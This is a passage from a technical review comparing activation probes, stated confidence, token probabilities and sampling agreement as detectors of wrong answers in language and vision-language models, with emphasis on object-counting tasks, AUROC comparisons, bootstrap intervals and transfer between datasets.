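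If there is too little data for a separate validation set, the experimenter can choose the layer by running a second round of cross-validation inside each training set. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead fixed four layer positions before seeing any results, at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, and used them for all twelve models.

### Detecting a bad input and predicting a wrong answer

A probe can pass strict checks and still fail to predict wrong answers if its training labels marked something else. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) used a program to generate 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps each. In some versions of each problem, the program replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one, and the model had to continue from there. The program created these errors by adding one, using the wrong operation or unit, multiplying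 by ten, or confusing the percentage removed with the percentage kept.

Goel and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell corrupted conversations from clean ones, then tested whether its score also predicted failure. They counted a failure when the model gave a wrong final answer to a problem it had solved in the clean version. The table shows the probe's AUROC for detecting corruption and for predicting failure on the five variants they tested.

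| Model | Detecting corruption | Predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning on | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The probe still detected errors in two checks. The first kept all versions of a problem in the same fold, so that the probe never trained on a near-copy of a test problem. This changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. The second trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, and the AUROC was at least 0.916 in every case. Errors made by adding one to the right answer were usually the hardest to detect.

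Part of the signal was nevertheless visible in the prompt. A probe on the average of the vectors that enter the first layer had an AUROC of about 0.91, and those vectors depend only on which tokens the prompt contains. A text-only baseline would probably have done well too.

The test's design makes the failure scores near 0.5 less surprising. The test used only corrupted conversations, and the probe flagged 96% to 100% of them, so it had little room to rank them. The definition of failure also limits how well an error detector can score. Qwen3-4B solved only 29.1% of the clean problems and 27.9% of the corrupted ones, and a problem it got wrong in both versions was labeled "no failure". Even a detector that identified every wrong final answer would therefore have an AUROC of only about 0.64 to 0.70. Goel and colleagues don't report the number of failures, but there can't have been many, because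 the model solved so few of the clean problems.

Their attempts to correct the answers are further evidence that the probe was not detecting what made the final answers wrong. When the model redid the corrupted step, the probe flagged only 32% to 39% of the conversations, but accuracy hardly improved. On 65 conversations with Qwen2.5-3B, redoing the step fixed 21 wrong answers but broke 16 right ones. Sampling four versions of the next step and keeping the one with the lowest probe score broke fewer right answers but also fixed fewer wrong ones. It fixed four answers on each model, and broke one on Qwen2.5-3B and none on Llama-3.1-8B.

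Before the experiment, the team also expected a probe score that stayed high over several steps to predict failure better than a single high score, but neither predicted failure.

Asking the models to state their confidence didn't help either. They almost always gave the highest or lowest scores, and Goel and colleagues found no clear difference in error rate between high-scoring and low-scoring answers, though they give no figures.

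With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%, while detection stayed almost unchanged. The drop in accuracy is odd for arithmetic, but a length limit may have cut the reasoning short, since the replies averaged only about 90 tokens.

For counting, the equivalent would be a probe trained to recognise crowded or blurred images. It might recognise them perfectly and still not help decide which counts to withhold, because the model counts some crowded images correctly. The July detectors were at least trained on labels that marked actual miscounts. Goel and colleagues did not train a probe to predict failure, so the activations may have contained information about failure that their corruption probe did not use.

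## Comparing the detectors on the same answers

An error probe can pass every check for shortcuts and still perform no better than a detector that needs fewer resources. Testing this requires using every detector to score the same answers, after training them all on the same labelled images.

### Fixing the answers and sharing the labels

For each image, the experimenter records the model's most probable count, and every detector scores that count. The probe uses the activations from the run that produced it. For P(True), the experimenter shows the model the count, while self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that match it. If a detector returns nothing usable for an image, the experimenter assigns a default score.

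Labels are easy to overlook. If the probe learns from 900 labelled images and stated confidence gets none, part of the probe's lead may come from the labels and not from the activations. The experimenter can use the same images to choose the wording of the confidence question, the sampling temperature and the number of samples, and then to fit a logistic regression on the scores:

p(wrong) = σ(b + w₁c + w₂s + v_a)

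Here c is the stated confidence, s is the agreement among samples, and v_a is an adjustment for how often the model is wrong when it states the count a. A regression on a single score can only keep or reverse that score's ranking of the answers, so much of the benefit of labels comes from combining scores and adding the stated count.

The detectors should also be tuned equally. A team that tries a probe at 36 layers but asks for confidence in only one wording has tuned only the probe. The team should use validation images to choose both the layer and the wording.

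### Intervals for a difference

An unusually easy set of test images tends to raise the AUROC of every detector, so the difference between two detectors is often more certain than either score alone. If the two AUROCs have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂ and their chance variations have a correlation of ρ, then

SE_difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ · SE₁ · SE₂)

Suppose a probe's AUROC is 0.05 higher than that of stated confidence on a test with about 90 errors, and each AUROC has a standard error of 0.026. If the correlation ρ between the two AUROC estimates were 0, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.02 to 0.12. At ρ = 0.6, it would run from 0.004 to 0.096, which just excludes zero.

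A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between two detectors' AUROCs without requiring ρ. It draws images at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. It keeps all the detectors' scores for each image together, computes both AUROCs and subtracts one from the other. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. If the test set includes several answers per image, the bootstrap has to draw each image with all its answers, because answers about the same image aren't independent.

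The difference between two detectors can be larger than chance would readily explain even when their separate intervals overlap. Ferdous gives separate intervals for stated confidence and token probability on photographs of food. With heavy glare, the interval is 0.55 to 0.83 for stated confidence and 0.80 to 0.98 for token probability. These overlap slightly, but even if the two scores varied independently, the difference of 0.22 would have an interval of about 0.05 to 0.39, which excludes zero.

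Bootstrapping cannot make up for having too few errors in the test. On the most strongly rotated photographs, the model got 99% right, with only one wrong answer, and the bootstrap interval for stated confidence ran from 0.50 to 0.50. Every resample that contains an error contains that same one, so the interval leaves out the main uncertainty, which is how the detector would score a different error.

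### Accuracy after discarding the doubtful answers

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a user will pick one. A second measure is the accuracy the user gets on the remaining answers after discarding those with the highest error scores.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ on this measure. Suppose a model gives ten answers, two of them wrong, and two detectors rank them from most to least doubtful. Detector A puts the wrong answers first and sixth, and detector B puts them third and fourth. Each detector correctly orders 12 of the 16 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so both have an AUROC of 0.75.

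| Answers discarded | Accuracy of the rest, A | Accuracy of the rest, B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 4 | 83% | 100% |

A is better for a user who can discard only two answers, and B is better for one who can discard four. If a model states 90% confidence for most answers, the ties mean that no threshold discards exactly a fifth of the answers, so the experimenter should choose among the tied answers at random and average the results over many draws.

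### Where the probe reads

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared probes with output scores and P(True) on the same answers. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it tested probes on activations from different tokens.

The models answered in free text, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". The team read the activations at several places, including the end of the question and the last token of the exact answer ("Hartford" in this example). They used linear probes and chose the layer using validation data. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA, Winobias (sentences that test whether a model resolves pronouns by gender stereotype) and maths problems. The first row uses the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer. A logit is the output layer's score for a token before it is converted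 to a probability.

| Detector | Mistral 7B: trivia | Winobias | Maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer logit | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
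| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe read at the exact answer scored highest in every column. It beat the lowest logit by a wide margin on Winobias, but by only 0.04 on trivia and 0.06 on maths for Llama. The probe read at the end of the question scored below the lowest logit on those two Llama tasks, so which detector did better there depended on where the activations were read.

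The baselines were not trained on labels, which would have helped in at least one case. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.40 on Winobias for Mistral, so fitting a regression to labels would have reversed its scores and raised the AUROC to about 0.60, still far below the probe's 0.92. The table doesn't include stated confidence or repeated sampling. The probes were also tested on the same kind of data they were trained on, and they lost their lead on tasks that required different skills.

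The July counting study read the activation at the end of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues gained 0.06 to 0.23 by reading it at the exact answer instead, so reading it at the digit is an easy improvement to try. The gain may be smaller for counting, because a model told to output only the count chooses it at the next token, whereas the models Orgad and colleagues tested still had a whole reply to write at the end of the question.

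### Sampling baselines that could not win

The June 2026 study by Aiersilan appears to favor probes much more clearly. It covered Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all quantized (their weights stored at a reduced precision of 4 bits each) to fit on a small graphics card. On each of four datasets, the best linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90, while no sampling method exceeded 0.54.

As noted earlier, the agreement score ignored the answers that the datasets supplied, but it would have been weak even without this flaw. Its main version took five replies of up to 64 tokens each and counted how many were exactly identical. If all five replies name Paris as the capital of France but each uses a different sentence, agreement is 0.2, the same as if they had named five different cities. When nearly every question gets the same score, nearly every pair is a tie and AUROC is close to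 0.5. Exact-match agreement had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.51 on all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

Aiersilan also tried a softer version that measures how similar the replies are in meaning. It scored between 0.43 and 0.54. This version solves the wording problem but still doesn't take the supplied answer into account. Using counts can avoid both problems.

The study is better evidence about the probes themselves. A small neural network never beat a linear probe by more than 0.01. The probes also worked well on models with 4-bit weights, so a user with one consumer graphics card can run them. But each test set held only about 80 answers. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, an AUROC of 0.914 on 40 right and 40 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.03.

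SelfCheckGPT, a sampling method that does check the given answer against sampled replies, performs closer to the probes. On the benchmark HaluBench, Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured an AUROC of 0.91 for two trained probes, more than 0.12 higher than SelfCheckGPT's.

### What the activations add

A probe can outperform each baseline individually and still add little when combined with all of them. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026), Li, Ma and Wang therefore trained a combination of output-based detectors on the same labels as the probe and measured how much adding the probe improved it.

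The team used two cybersecurity tasks. In the open task, a model names the standard identifier for an attack technique or software weakness, and a reply containing an identifier that doesn't exist counts as an error. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four options.

The combined detector used five kinds of information: the answer itself, its format, its text, the question, and a group of generation signals. In the multiple-choice task, the generation signals were the probabilities of the four letters and the agreement among sampled replies. The open task also included stated confidence. The team trained one logistic regression on each kind of information and another to combine their five scores. The probe, also a logistic regression, then supplied a sixth score. It had the same training data and range of settings, and it read a layer the team had fixed in advance.

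| Model and task | Output-based | Probe alone | Both | Gain from the probe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |

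All four paired intervals exclude zero, so the activations contained extra information. But the probe's own score was a poor measure of how much, since the probe scored highest on the open task, where it added least. On that task, a regression using only the identifiers in Qwen's reply reached 0.983, probably because the same invented identifiers appeared in both the training and test data. This regression corresponds to a counting baseline that uses only the number the model stated.

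The multiple-choice task resembles counting more closely, because the answer is a single token from a short list. On Qwen, the generation signals alone reached about 0.826, nearly matching the probe's 0.829. Training a small classifier on several output signals may therefore remove much of a probe's usual lead over token probability.

The team also tested the detectors without the generation signals. The score of the output-based detector for Qwen's multiple-choice answers fell from 0.820 to 0.568, and the apparent gain from adding the probe rose from 0.029 to 0.257. A study with this weaker baseline would therefore have reported a gain almost nine times as large, even though the score of the combined detector fell from 0.849 to 0.825.

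Llama usually explained its choice, and when the team added its full reply to the output-based baseline detector, the probe's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 (interval 0.026 to 0.052). Qwen mostly wrote just the letter, and its gain hardly changed when the team did the same.

The probe's classifier also matters. With a small neural network instead of logistic regression, the gain on Qwen's multiple-choice answers was only 0.005, and its interval included zero.

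### All three detectors on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a probe on the 842 trivia and maths questions they used to compare stated confidence with agreement among ten samples. They recalibrated the scores from all three detectors on labelled questions.

They report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and predicting the models' average accuracy of 28% for every question would give 0.202. Stated confidence scored 0.171, the probe 0.152 and agreement among samples 0.147. Resolution, where higher is better, gave the same order, with 0.032 for stated confidence, 0.052 for the probe and 0.064 for agreement among samples.

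Sampling did best here, slightly ahead of the probe. But the team trained the probe to predict whether the model's ten samples for a question disagreed more than usual, not whether an answer was correct, so the probe was imitating the sampling detector. A probe trained on correctness might have done better.

The answers also came from ten combinations of model and question set, which differed in difficulty. The raw scores of the probe and stated confidence were almost uncorrelated (0.09). Recalibrating them within each combination raised the correlation to 0.83, mostly because both scores then reflected how hard each set was. Part of every detector's resolution therefore comes from which set a question belongs to. Comparing right and wrong answers within each set would remove that part.

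### Vision-language models

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* compared probes with sampling on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. It used 1,000 questions from POPE's hardest version, which asks about objects that would plausibly be in the scene. Each probe's layer was chosen on validation data.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
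|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The probe scored clearly higher than the other methods on two models and lower than sampling on the third. The gap between the first two rows is puzzling. For a one-word answer, agreement between samples should only approximate the probability of that word, as it does for a single digit, so it shouldn't score about 0.25 higher. Perhaps the models wrote longer replies, or the recorded probability belonged to a token other than the deciding "yes" or "no". Until someone explains the gap, the first row is a doubtful estimate of how well output probabilities can detect errors.

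Training on labels may also have helped the probe on this task. If a model errs mainly by saying "yes" to absent objects, its "yes" answers are more likely to be wrong than its "no" answers. A probe can learn this pattern from its training data, which gives it an advantage over a confidence score, which isn't fitted to labels. A baseline that predicts errors from the model's answer alone would show how much this contributes.

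The probe's lead was less consistent on other tasks. Across POPE and three sets of more varied questions, it beat the answer's probability in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, the answer's probability scored 0.892 and the probe 0.795. The study doesn't report this comparison for its 1,000 counting questions with manually checked answers.

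*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.78 for agreement among ten samples and up to 0.96 for a probe. These figures match those for LLaVA, and both papers give the same correlation of 0.43 between agreement and correctness, so this is probably the same experiment rather than an independent confirmation.

### What each detector needs

The table lists what each detector requires beyond generating the answer, assuming the user sends each follow-up question about that one answer as a new request.

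| Detector | Labels before first use | Access | Extra tokens to generate | Extra runs over the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | None | Token probabilities | None | None |
| Confidence in the same reply | None | Chat | A few | None |
| Confidence asked afterwards | None | Chat | A few | 1 |
| P(True) | None | Token probabilities | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement, ten reasoned samples | None | Chat | Ten full replies | 10 |
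| Agreement, ten altered images | None | Chat | 10 or more | 10 |
| Error probe | Hundreds to thousands | Weights | None | None |

Reusing stored results removes the extra runs in every row except the one for altered images.

"None" in the second column refers only to producing a score, since choosing a threshold still takes labels.

The number of labels a probe needs depends on what it predicts. Aiersilan trained each probe on about 280 answers, and the July team used 936 images per drawn set. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict what share of a model's answers to a question would be right. They used 2,048 to 8,192 questions per task, holding out a fifth for testing, and generated 32 answers to each. This produced 65,536 to 262,144 answers per task, but a program checked them by searching the text for the correct answer. Answers to counting questions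 can also be checked automatically, because one true count is enough to label any number of sampled answers to an image.

Computation is a small part of the cost of building a probe. Collecting activations from 936 images takes 936 runs of the model, about as many as checking 94 answers with ten altered images each. Training the probe adds little computation. For photographs, the main expense is paying people to count the objects.

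### Combining detectors

In the October results, the probe and the output-based scores together did better than either alone on every task. *CLOSE* (2026) found something similar when detecting objects that a VLM's caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. Asking the model whether each object was there and using the probability of "yes" as the score gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. Adding a linear score based on the activation at the first token of each mention raised this to 0.92 to 0.96.

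The improvement looks small because the question alone already worked well. Among objects to which the model had given similar probabilities of "yes", those probabilities separated real objects from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77. Adding the activations raised the AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.86. The combination changed the decision for only 4.5% to 10.6% of the objects, all close to the threshold.

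If a second detector changes so few decisions, it may not have to run on every answer. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) applies this idea to text models that offer only chat access. It samples several answers from the first model and measures their agreement. It runs a second model and compares the two models' answers only when that agreement falls in a middle range. The second model helped even when it was weaker than the first.

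With access to the weights, the cheaper order is to run the probe on every answer and sample only for the doubtful ones. If the probe sends a fraction f of the answers to be sampled K times, the average number of extra samples per answer is

f · K

At f = 0.2 and K = 10, this is 2 instead of 10. The user might choose cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.8 on validation images, then accept answers with a probe score below 0.2, withhold those above 0.8, and sample for the rest.

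An answer should not be accepted automatically when all its samples agree, because they may all repeat the same error, as Tan and colleagues found. A logistic regression on the probe score and the agreement can estimate how much weight to give each. It should be fitted to the middle group of answers, because those are the only ones it will be used on.

With this arrangement, any error that the probe scores below 0.2 gets no second check, even if ten samples would have disagreed. The user can estimate how many of these errors repeated sampling would have caught by running it on a small random share of the answers that the probe accepts. There appears to be no published test of a probe followed by selective sampling on counting tasks.

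Another option is to choose one detector for each model. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* recommends the probe if its AUROC on validation data is at least 0.90, and sampling otherwise. For PaliGemma, this correctly selects sampling. But a fixed cutoff doesn't account for how well sampling does. If the probe scored 0.85 and sampling 0.79, the rule would select sampling, even though it does worse and takes more compute. Comparing both on the validation images avoids this.

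The same paper suggests training a probe to imitate sampling, so that one run estimates how closely ten samples would agree. The probe that Ghosh and colleagues trained on disagreement does roughly this, and kept about 81% of the resolution of real sampling. Training it required samples but no correct answers, which would be useful for photographs whose objects nobody has counted. However, if the model repeats an error in every sample, the training labels mark that error as consistent, so training does not teach the probe to flag it.

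## Testing the probe on another dataset

A probe that outperforms other detectors on its own dataset may not do so on other kinds of images. For example, a probe trained on drawn shapes, which a program can label automatically, might not detect miscounts in photographs. El-Shangiti and colleagues didn't test this kind of transfer, so most of the evidence on it comes from probes for errors on sums and trivia questions.

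### Twenty transfer tests per model

The five July datasets allow a simple experiment. The experimenter trains a probe on each dataset and tests every probe on all five, which fills a grid of 25 cells. Five cells repeat the ordinary test, with training and test images from the same dataset. The other 20 are transfer tests:

| What changes between training and test | Cells |
|---|---|
| Either the mix of colours or the mix of shapes | 8 |
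| Both the mix of colours and the mix of shapes | 4 |
| From drawings to photographs | 4 |
| From photographs to drawings | 4 |

Colour is probably the smallest change. In the one-colour sets, the program picks each image's colour from a list of ten, so a probe trained on such a set has been trained on all ten colours. The only difference in colour is that the new images contain several at once.

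Shape seems to matter more, at least for Qwen3-VL-8B. On one-colour drawings, its error rate is 9% when all the objects have the same shape and 33% when the shapes vary. With mixed colours, the rates are 8% and 21%. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) also found that VLMs count poorly when an image contains several types of object, and suggests that the models have trouble telling the types apart. If so, some errors on mixed shapes have a different cause from errors on identical circles, and the training data for a probe trained on the circles contains no examples of those errors.

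Photographs differ from the drawings in nearly every way, including background, size, overlap and lighting. If a probe trained on drawings fails on photographs, the grid won't show which difference was responsible. A few intermediate sets would help, such as drawings with overlapping shapes, then the same shapes on a photographic background, then cut-out photographs of objects on white. CountBench also has no pictures of a single object, so the experimenter should leave the one-object drawings out of the comparison.

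Each drawn set supplies 936 training images and CountBench only about 240, so the experimenter should also train the drawn-set probes on 240 images to compare them fairly with probes trained on photographs. The experimenter has to choose the layer and type of probe using the training dataset, because a user with a new dataset has no labels to choose them with.

Transfer tests have one advantage over ordinary ones, which is a larger test set. A probe trained on one drawn set has seen none of the images in the others, so all 1,170 images of another set can be used for testing. For Qwen3-VL-8B on drawings with mixed colours and one shape, that gives about 90 errors instead of 18. Five-fold cross-validation also scores all 1,170 images, using probes trained on that same set, so a paired bootstrap can compare these scores with the transferred probe's.

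A transferred probe's AUROC means little without two other scores on the same test images. The AUROC of a probe trained on the test dataset shows how much was available to detect. If that is 0.90 and the transferred probe reaches 0.80, the transferred probe has kept three quarters of the advantage over guessing:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75

Comparing the transferred probe's AUROC with that of the answer-token probability shows whether the probe is worth using. Token probability needs no training data, so changing the dataset can't create a mismatch between training and test data.

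High scores when a probe is trained on one drawn set and tested on another still wouldn't prove that it detects errors. All four sets cover the same counts, so a probe that only detects crowding would transfer almost perfectly. It might even do well on photographs if the model's activations for them also contain the approximate count. Tests across datasets therefore need to compare wrong and right answers only among images with the same true count, just as tests within one dataset do.

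### Counts above nine

Some of the July detectors cannot work on images with more than nine objects, whatever the model's activations contain. The logistic and MLP count probes choose from nine classes, one for each count from 1 to 9, so they will give a picture of twelve objects a count of 9 or less. If the user compares that count with the model's typed answer, every answer of 10 or more will look wrong, even when it is correct.

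Logistic-Separately, which compares two of these probes, can miss errors and can also flag correct answers. Suppose the model answers "11" to the picture of twelve objects and both probes give 9. The detector misses the error because the probes agree. If the model answers "12" but the probes give 8 and 9, their disagreement leads the detector to flag a correct answer.

The circular probe has a different problem. Sun and colleagues designed it to read one digit of a sum, where going from 9 back to 0 is correct. With counts, this puts 11 in the same place as 1, so at best the probe reads the last digit. Two circular probes could still tell 12 from 11, by reading 2 and 1, and would miss only errors that are multiples of ten, such as "3" for thirteen objects. But this would work only if the activation for twelve objects resembled the one for two, and images with at most nine objects provide no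 evidence of that.

A linear count probe can output any number, but it did poorly even on counts from one to nine. The MLP and Circular-Jointly, which are trained directly on the error label, can also be used on higher counts because they output a probability of error. However, they may flag every image with a count above nine just because it is crowded. Small models miscount most such images, so this would give a high F1 without distinguishing correct counts from wrong ones.

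Two-digit answers also affect which token position the probe should read from. If a model writes one digit per token, its first token after the question is "1" for any count from 10 to 19, and it chooses between 12 and 13 one token later. Sun and colleagues trained their probes on only the first digit of three-digit sums, because most of the model's errors there involved that digit. But a model that miscounts twelve objects as thirteen gets the first digit right, so for counts above nine, the builder should try the activation from which the model predicts the last digit.

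Pang and colleagues avoided the upper limit by using a probe to detect black stones at each of a Go board's 361 points and adding up the detections, rather than having the probe predict the total. The decision at each point is the same whether the board has 40 stones or 120, which helps explain why the total stayed correct so far beyond the training range. However, small error rates add up. If each decision had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, all 361 would be right only 70% of the time. The method would also be harder to apply to photographs, because they have no grid and one object may cover dozens of patches or share a patch with its neighbour.

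An error probe could not have generalised in the same way, because the tiny model never miscounted a board within its training range and so gave no wrong answers to train one on. Above 49, it mostly answered 49 or a small number such as 5 or 6, or gave no answer. A probe trained on near misses, such as "8" for seven circles, might not recognise these errors. Comparing the summed total with the model's answer would catch nearly all of them.

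The stone probe reads the output of the image encoder, while the July error probes read the part of the model that writes the answer. Pang and colleagues have some evidence that the quantity reaches that part. They trained the tiny model on at most 49 stones to judge whether an image and a string of characters contained the same number of items. It was still more than 70% accurate with 50 to 99 stones, though it could not name any of those counts correctly, and its accuracy fell to chance above 100. In Qwen3-VL-32B, with up to 20 stones, linear probes read the quantity with over 99% accuracy through the first 40 layers of the language part. Accuracy declined slightly over the last 20 or so layers, which is a reason to try middle layers when testing a probe on larger counts.

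### Ranking and threshold

A transferred probe can rank answers well and still flag far too many or too few of them. AUROC measures only the ranking, but El-Shangiti and colleagues flagged answers that scored at least 0.5, and that score corresponds to a different error rate on each dataset.

They weighted the training examples to make up for the imbalance between wrong and right answers. If the weighting gives both groups equal influence, the score s of a well-fitted probe relates to the actual probability p that the answer is wrong by

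p / (1 − p) = [e / (1 − e)] · [s / (1 − s)]

where e is the error rate. At s = 0.5 the last factor is 1, so p equals e. A score of 0.5 then says only that the answer is as likely to be wrong as any other answer on that dataset. The table shows what three scores would mean for Qwen3-VL-8B on two of the drawn sets.

| Score | One colour, mixed shapes (33% errors) | Mixed colours, one shape (8% errors) |
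|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 43% |

To flag only the answers that are more likely wrong than right, the threshold would need to be 1 − e, which is 0.67 on the harder set and 0.92 on the easier one. Keeping it at 0.5 would produce many false alarms, especially on the easier set.

The formula assumes that right answers produce the same kind of activation on both datasets, that wrong answers do too, and that only the proportion of wrong answers changes. Photographs will probably also change the activations. If the average activation moves by δ, the sum inside a linear probe moves by w · δ. If that shift is 2, an answer that would have scored 0.30 scores 0.76, and the probe flags it. If every answer moves by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold no longer works.

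The safest fix is to label perhaps a hundred images from the new dataset, because the user can then choose a new threshold and check that the ranking still works. Without labels, the user can flag a fixed share of answers, such as the 10% with the highest scores. Subtracting the new dataset's average activation before applying the probe also removes the common shift. But if the model makes more errors on the new images, the average score should rise, and the subtraction removes that rise too.

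A transfer test should report AUROC, and precision and recall at the threshold chosen on the training dataset. A probe with a good AUROC but poor precision may need only a new threshold, while a probe with an AUROC near 0.5 needs retraining.

### From sums to word problems

Sun and colleagues obtained the most encouraging transfer result. They trained error detectors on bare three-digit sums such as 327 + 471, then applied them without further training to steps in GSM8K word problems. These detectors were about 85% accurate, compared with 80% to 90% for detectors trained on the word problems themselves, so changing the dataset reduced accuracy very little.

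However, only the text around each sum changed, from a short list of sums to a story and several lines of working. The model was still Gemma 2 2B, and the team kept only word problems that could be solved by addition alone. They told the model to write each step as an equation, and they read the activation at the equals sign, as they had for the bare sums. The detectors still had to predict only whether the first digit was right.

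The test was also easy for the threshold because the team had balanced both datasets so that about half of the answers were wrong. An ordinary set of word problems would contain a smaller share of errors, so the same detector would raise more false alarms for every error it caught.

The team tested one detector in practice by using it to choose which of 685 steps the model should redo. It flagged 200, and 178 of those (89%) were wrong when the team checked the whole number and not just its first digit. Roughly half the steps in the dataset were wrong.

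Transfer to word problems doesn't by itself show that a probe reads the model's own result, because a probe that had learned to add the two numbers itself would also transfer. Sun and colleagues checked this at an early layer, where probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. A probe that did the addition itself would have worked there too, but probes for the sum worked well only in much later layers. They conclude that the probe probably refines a partial result the model has already computed.

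For counting, the closest equivalent is a change to the picture that doesn't affect the counting, such as a new background colour. The result makes it more likely that a probe would still work under the eight smallest shifts in the grid. It is much weaker evidence about photographs, where the model may first have to identify the objects.

### Transfer among ten datasets

Orgad and colleagues tested a far wider range of shifts. Their ten datasets included trivia, questions about film roles, sentences with ambiguous pronouns, maths problems and film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others, for two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

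Most of the transferred probes' AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, a score that needs no training. Some of their success may come from information already visible in the output probabilities rather than from a general error signal.

That comparison was more demanding on some datasets than on others. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, the lowest logit had an AUROC of 0.87 on film reviews, so a transferred probe could be quite good and still score lower. On Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, the lowest logit's AUROC was only 0.48, so a probe just had to do better than guessing.

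Two choices made the transferred probes look better than they would in use. For every test dataset, the team used the layer and token that worked best on that dataset, which requires labels that a user facing new data doesn't have. They also reported

max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 counts as 0.8. The purpose was to detect whether the two datasets share a direction even if its meaning is reversed. A user would get no benefit from the reversed probe, because it would flag the right answers and pass the wrong ones, and only labels from the new dataset would reveal this.

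On a small test set, the same formula makes a detector that guesses at random look slightly useful. With 18 wrong and 216 right answers, as for Qwen3-VL-8B on one of the drawn sets, such a detector's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07. The formula replaces every result below 0.5 with one the same distance above it, which raises the average to about 0.56. This bias hardly affects Orgad and colleagues' results, because they had thousands of test answers for most datasets, but a counting study should report the AUROC without this adjustment.

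Both choices favour the probes, which makes their failure to beat the logits more convincing. Some tasks that require similar skills were exceptions. Probes transferred between sets of factual questions, and between the pronoun puzzles and a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of error. But grouping tasks by skill doesn't explain why a probe trained on trivia transferred to maths problems better than one trained on maths transferred to trivia, and they couldn't identify the reason.

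### From trivia to other facts and to mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared a transferred probe with stated confidence. They read the activation at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, as El-Shangiti and colleagues did for counting. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. It takes the average activation for questions the model answered correctly, subtracts the average for those it got wrong, and scores a new activation h by how far it lies along that direction:

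w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages, and a low score predicts an error. The probe was trained on TriviaQA and its layer was chosen there too, so no information from the other datasets could leak into it.

The other datasets consist of questions about which country a city is in, what year a well-known person was born, and who won an Olympic event, along with simple sums such as 5 plus 2 and GSM8K word problems. Each cell below shows the probe's AUROC, then the AUROC of the model's stated confidence.

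| Model | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.50 / 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.51 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.88 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
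| Mistral 7B | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.53 |
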